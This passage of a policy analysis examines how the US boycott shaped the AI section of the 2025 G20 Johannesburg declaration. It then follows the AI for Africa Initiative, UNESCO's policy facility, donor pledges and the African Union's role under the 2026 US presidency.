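The simplest reading of these events is that the United States could block a text only when it took part. Phiri's reply to the embassy rests on this idea, and the sequence of events fits it. An American representative rejected the digital ministers' declaration on 29 September, and eight weeks later the leaders adopted a declaration with an AI section while the American seat was empty.

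The United States objected in both September and November. It was also absent for most of the drafting in Cape Town, and its note of 15 November was at least as blunt as its September position. South Africa's response changed more. In September it accepted that one refusal was enough to turn a declaration into a chair's statement, but in November it did not. Argentina's case supports this. Argentina had taken part in the negotiations and sent its foreign minister to the summit, and when it refused to endorse the declaration there, Ramaphosa still went ahead. The American boycott probably made that decision easier, since overruling an absent country is less awkward, and the phrase "who gathered in Johannesburg" would not have helped if an American delegation had been present.

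The leaders' four paragraphs on AI contain almost none of the detail in the digital ministers' long text, which the United States had blocked. They most closely resemble the Task Force statement, which the United States may not have opposed.

### The finance ministers' meetings

G20 finance ministers and central bank governors also met under South Africa's presidency, and their record helps show how much American attendance mattered. In Cape Town in February, they failed to agree on a communiqué, the finance ministers' equivalent of a declaration. The G20's *Chair's Summary, 1st Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Meeting* (2025) records that "there was not consensus". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had stayed away, but his absence may not explain the failure.

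The finance ministers of China, Japan, India and Canada also cancelled, according to VOA's *Absences and disputes mar G20 finance chiefs' talks* (2025). The United States did have a senior figure there, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell, as Newsday (2025) reported. South Africa's central bank governor, Lesetja Kganyago, told reporters that "every country was represented". According to TimesLIVE (2025), the disagreements were over sustainable finance, changes to the global debt system and financial sector issues.

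In July the same group met in Durban and did agree on a communiqué, "consented to by all members" in the words of the South African Reserve Bank (2025). The American delegation was more junior this time. Bessent and Powell both stayed away, and the United States sent Michael Kaplan of the Treasury and Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair. (Reports differ on Kaplan's rank: Business Day (2025) calls him deputy secretary, while the Reuters report in ThePrint has the more specific "acting under secretary of the Treasury for international affairs".)

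So a communiqué required a US representative, though not necessarily a senior one, to be present and accept the wording. Insiders told Business Day that members had found cautious language on climate change and trade imbalances that suited both the United States and China. Danny Bradlow of the South African Institute of International Affairs called the result a win for South Africa, "even though there is not much content in the communique". The United States also took part in the trade working group, which produced an agreed ministerial text.

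The United States had already joined a consensus text negotiated by finance officials under South Africa in July, which is hard to reconcile with the embassy's claim in November that it could not support consensus on any document negotiated under South Africa. By November the United States seems to have objected to the presidency itself as much as to any wording, so more careful drafting of the AI paragraphs probably would not have won its signature. The comparison has limits, because finance officials have long experience of agreeing on texts together and their subjects are usually less political. An AI text about human rights and African sovereignty would have been harder to agree on even in July.

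### Does the text carry any weight?

A more pessimistic reading is that South Africa got its declaration, but the US boycott defeated its purpose. Research ICT Africa had blamed US and Chinese corporations for driving AI. China sent its premier, Li Qiang, but the US government rejected the declaration before it was adopted. Many of the companies with the computing power, money and expertise that the leaders wanted for Africa are based in the United States.

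The lack of an American signature is a real weakness, but signing would have changed less than it might seem. It would not have obliged any company to give anything, and American companies can still contribute without it. The United States had already accepted nearly the same list of safeguards in New Delhi, and it backed the AI Principles in 2019, during Trump's first term. South Africa and the African Union did lose the ability to remind American officials of their own government's promise. That loss is larger for AI for Africa, which was new, than for the safeguards.

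The other members' support was also weaker than a declaration implies. Kirton calculates that only 67% of members sent their leaders, the lowest share ever. The Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, called the summit a triumph for Africa "on paper" and asked whether its declaration would survive Trump, whose government was about to take the chair and might have dropped the declaration even if it had signed it.

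The evidence best supports a third view, that the boycott made little difference to what the leaders promised on AI. The word "voluntary" appears twice in the AI section, once for the AI for Africa platform and once for the contributions to it. Ramburuth and colleagues counted 27 uses in the whole declaration, compared with 8 in the Rio declaration and 30 in the New Delhi one. The United States fully supported the New Delhi text, so the boycott hardly explains the soft wording.

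The edits between September and November also suggest that American pressure was not what held the other members back on AI. The wording on computing power, the resource African developers most obviously lack, became weaker once the United States stopped negotiating. If American pressure had been the obstacle, it should have become stronger. Some governments may have softened the text to keep Argentina on board or to leave room for the Americans to return. But nineteen members were willing to override American objections to have a declaration, and they still would not write that they themselves would promote access to computing power in Africa.

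## The AI for Africa Initiative and the policy facility since the summit

The leaders did not say who should provide Africa with computing power. The most likely channel was the AI for Africa Initiative, the voluntary platform they had just welcomed. South Africa had outlined a programme of that name before its presidency began, but in September 2025 the G20 Task Force credited the AU with developing it in collaboration with the presidency. Crediting the AU may have been partly a courtesy, but it also made practical sense, because the AU would still have a G20 seat and an AI strategy to carry out after South Africa's presidency ended.

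### How AI for Africa is meant to work

The initiative has four building blocks: computing power, talent and training, representative data sets, and infrastructure. The Conversation's *AI in Africa* (2025) reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity and that only about 5% of its AI specialists have the resources they need for advanced research.

After the summit, iAfrica, a technology news site, reported that participating countries would be able to share computing power, data sets and training capacity through the platform. For example, a government with a public supercomputer might give a university in Nairobi some hours on it each month, while another government sends lecturers. Borrowed computing time would help researchers immediately, but the lender could withdraw it. The leaders had also said that Africa should develop its own AI capabilities. Data centres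 in Africa would do more to meet that goal but would cost far more. European countries have pooled over $8 billion for high-performance computing, according to The Conversation.

Data sets are probably a cheaper place to start. The Lacuna Fund has already helped researchers across Africa build more than 75 open data sets on subjects such as crop yields and under-served languages. Its work, done without the initiative, suggests that modest voluntary contributions could achieve something here, even if they would cover very little of the cost of a data centre.

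South Africa also planned a conference to bring together projects from African countries and raise resources. It opened in Cape Town on 30 September 2025, the same day as the Task Force's ministerial meeting. (The African Technology Policy Studies Network's *ATPS Highlights Progress in Responsible AI for Agriculture* (2025), about a farming project on show there, credits the event to a research network led by Canadian and Swedish aid bodies, so two gatherings may have run together.)

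Selma Malika Haddadi, the deputy chairperson of the AU Commission, spoke for the initiative's African owners. In her *Keynote Statement*, she said Africans were "no longer willing to just be consumers of AI solutions designed elsewhere". She called for investment in computing power and African-owned intellectual property, and closed by asking for "the expected support" for the initiative, without naming a sum or saying who would run the programme from day to day.

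The initiative seems to have started without a fund of its own. At the same conference, the South Centre (2025) referred to an "AI for Africa Fund" as one of several financing mechanisms still being explored. It also warned that national AI strategies, AU frameworks and the digital trade rules of Africa's free-trade area, which overlap, could conflict. Money alone would not solve this problem, since a shared data set is of limited use if researchers in other countries cannot lawfully download it.

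### What governments offered

Britain made the most concrete offer. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*, published the day after the conference opened, presents two projects as a response to AI for Africa. One is the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, a £2.75 million scheme that will fund experiments to find out which AI tools benefit people in Africa and Asia. The British foreign ministry is contributing £1 million.

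The other is an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace at the University of Cape Town. It is meant to train researchers and officials to detect harm from AI, and to build detection tools in several African languages. South Africa's own plans had largely left out safety, and the hub, one of the few parts of the package that dealt with it, was funded by a foreign donor.

Both projects look worthwhile, but neither provides computing power for African developers. The hub is the twelfth laboratory in an existing British and Canadian programme, so Britain might have paid for it anyway. Governments often use summits to announce spending they had already planned, and it is hard to tell from a press release how much the initiative changed.

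Germany was vaguer. The German development ministry (BMZ)'s *AI for Africa Conference 2025* (2025) records "strong interest in the formal commitments made by G20 members" and the value of German programmes already under way in South Africa, but no new pledge.

Neither the Task Force's statement nor the leaders' AI section specifies a secretariat, budget or amount of computing capacity for the initiative. iAfrica reported that timelines and operational details would follow the summit, but it is unclear whether they did. The G20 Research Group in Toronto assesses how well members keep their summit promises, but such an assessment would be of little help here, because a government that has "encouraged" voluntary contributions has arguably kept its word even if none arrive.

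### Money from other programmes

Around the time of the summit, the United Arab Emirates reportedly pledged $1 billion for AI in Africa, several hundred times Britain's £1 million. The newsletter Kini AI Update's *The G20 "Family Meeting" in South Africa* lists the Emirates first among the developments under the "AI for Africa" declaration, but this is weak evidence that the money belongs to the initiative. The Emirates are not a G20 member, the leaders' paragraph on AI for Africa does not name any donor, and a government can announce a fund at a summit while keeping full control of it. It is uncertain who manages the money and how much of it has reached African projects. It is safer to treat the pledge as a separate Emirati programme unless the AU or the Emirates have linked it to the initiative.

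A separate USD 100 million start-up fund came from the B20, the G20's business forum. The organisers still had to decide how to govern the fund and find its main investors before start-ups could apply, although WeeTracker's headline, *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund*, implies that it was already complete. They presented the fund as complementary to AI for Africa and the policy facility.

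The programme most easily mistaken for a result of the presidency is the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched with partners in Nairobi in February 2026. They want to steer $1 billion a year into AI in Africa for a decade, and think this could contribute to 25 million new jobs by 2035. Much of the money would come from governments and private investors. In each country the partners would:

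- analyse where AI could raise productivity;
- prepare public and private projects until they are ready for financing;
- bring governments and investors together to pay for them.

In an October 2026 press release, the bank described the programme as moving "from launch to delivery" (*African Development Bank and UNDP Advance Ai 10 Billion Initiative*, allAfrica, 2026). The programme was to begin with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027.

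The release makes no link to South Africa's presidency. The bank and UNDP had both advised the Task Force as knowledge partners, so ideas may have passed between them, but the bank bases its case on its own 2025 report on productivity, which estimates that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035. BMZ's estimate is nearly three times as high, at $2.9 trillion by 2030. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but neither seems reliable enough to use in a government budget.

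### How a government would use the policy facility

The Technology Policy Assistance Facility (TPAF) should need less money than AI for Africa because UNESCO offers advice rather than equipment. The Task Force described it as open to "G20 members and beyond", so both member countries such as Brazil and non-member countries such as Malawi could use it.

The G20 texts don't explain how to apply or what happens next, but UNESCO's older services suggest how the facility would probably work. If a ministry wanted to write its first national AI law, UNESCO's advisers could start with the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which assesses how prepared a country is for AI and identifies gaps in its laws or skills. They could then comment on the ministry's draft and show how other countries had dealt with the same problem. If the government later wanted to use AI to decide who receives a welfare payment,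 officials could apply UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment to the system before using it.

UNESCO was already doing most of this. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) describes UNESCO's AI Ethics Experts Without Borders network, which uses both of these tools and gives governments tailored policy advice on demand. Capital Ethiopia's *AI in Africa* (2025) reports that by the time of the Cape Town conference, UNESCO had worked with 77 countries, 29 of them African, on putting its 2021 AI ethics principles into national policy. UNESCO also planned to train 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial staff. According to an ITU listing, it offered six-month courses on AI ethics in 2026 to officials from Africa and small island states, with applications open until the end of July.

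Governments can get help with AI policy through these services, but it would be a mistake to credit them to TPAF, because UNESCO ran several of them before the facility existed and nothing clearly connects the others to it. By December 2026, no public record had emerged of TPAF itself advising a country. UNESCO may still have used the facility, since ministries may prefer to get advice on a draft law in private, and UNESCO may be doing the work under another programme's name. It is still hard to see what the facility adds to UNESCO's existing advice.

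### The American presidency

UNESCO can run TPAF regardless of who chairs the G20, and the AU can largely do the same with AI for Africa. Further G20 work on AI depended on the United States, which took over the presidency in December 2025. Research ICT Africa had anticipated this difficulty as delegates left Cape Town. It called the digital agenda "vague and non-committal" and asked how people working on AI policy could sustain their partnerships.

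The new chair promised to return the G20 to its core mission of economic growth and prosperity. Peter Fabricius describes the results in the Institute for Security Studies' *Has the AU successfully taken Africa's G20 baton from South Africa?* (2026). South Africa had held about 130 official meetings, 25 of them ministerial. The American programme had four ministerial meetings before the leaders' summit, and Fabricius writes that the United States dropped almost all of the development agenda. (allAfrica's *Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's G20 Baton From South Africa?* (2026) is a reprint of his article, so the two are really one source.)

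The United States also excluded South Africa. The G20 has no charter, so it has no procedure for expelling a member, but the host controls the invitations. At the end of October, The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reported that the American list for the Miami summit, on 14 and 15 December, left out South Africa and added Poland. South Africa would therefore not be at the summit to defend the AI agenda it had written.

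Two members of national delegations told the South China Morning Post that American negotiators had pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender from the Miami declaration (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). The United States wanted to concentrate on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". Both delegates spoke anonymously and were plainly unhappy with the hosts, so they give only one side's view. Their account does fit the shorter programme that Fabricius describes.

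AI remained on the G20's agenda, although it was not on the delegates' list of American priorities. Innovation was one of the American themes, and the ministers at Chapel Hill had agreed on a text on AI that mostly leaves policy to each country. South Africa had created the AI Task Force for 2025 only, so it would continue only if the next chair renewed it. Renewal seems unlikely in a year with so few meetings, though officials could have continued some of the task force's work elsewhere.

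Fabricius reports that some members, mainly Western, had complained in private that South Africa's G20 agenda was large and unwieldy. He thinks pruning the agenda could even encourage new approaches to paying for development, but he calls Trump's pruning "surely excessive".

### The African Union on its own

South Africa's exclusion left the AU as the only African participant in the G20, three years after it joined. SABC News' *Africa must continue to pursue unity at political and economic level* mentions a growing debate over whether the AU should boycott the Miami summit in solidarity with South Africa, which had helped the AU gain membership. A boycott would have shown opposition to the exclusion, but it would also have left no African member at the summit to object to anything.

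The AU prepared for the year instead. In April 2026 it held a retreat in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, to agree African positions and draw up a roadmap. The AU official Willy Nyamitwe told the meeting that the test of the AU's G20 membership was its "tangible impact" on industrialisation, debt and inclusive growth. AI was not among his examples. Equatorial Guinea's foreign minister mentioned digital transformation and argued that the American themes suited Africa's aims quite well. The AU also announced that it had appointed a special envoy for the G20. Paul-Simon Handy of the Institute for Security Studies says that South Africa has been helping behind the scenes to frame the AU's contribution, so the AU can still draw on some of that country's experience despite its exclusion.

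Results are harder to find. The AU does not seem to have published the roadmap, and Handy's colleague Priyal Singh complains that the AU has said little publicly about its negotiating aims or gains. At a meeting of finance ministers in Asheville, North Carolina, around the start of September, China withheld its support from four paragraphs, so the United States had to issue a chair's statement, the same kind of text it had pressed South Africa to accept. China had shown that a member could refuse individual paragraphs without leaving the talks, but the AU accepted all of them, including one that welcomed the "successful streamlining" of the finance agenda.

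This evidence concerns finance, and Fabricius does not discuss AI. The AU may have argued for computing power and African data sets in meetings that left no public record, and it can pursue its AI strategy within Africa until 2030 whatever the G20 does. But the AU did not publicly protest the loss of South Africa's debt and development agenda, so it probably did not fight much harder over AI.

Fabricius suggests that the AU may be choosing to sit out the American presidency and wait for Britain, which takes the chair in 2027. He warns that after a quiet year Africa may find that the G20 offers it no more than it did under the Americans. On AI, waiting is a reasonable bet, because Britain was the member that responded to AI for Africa with funding, though only £1 million.
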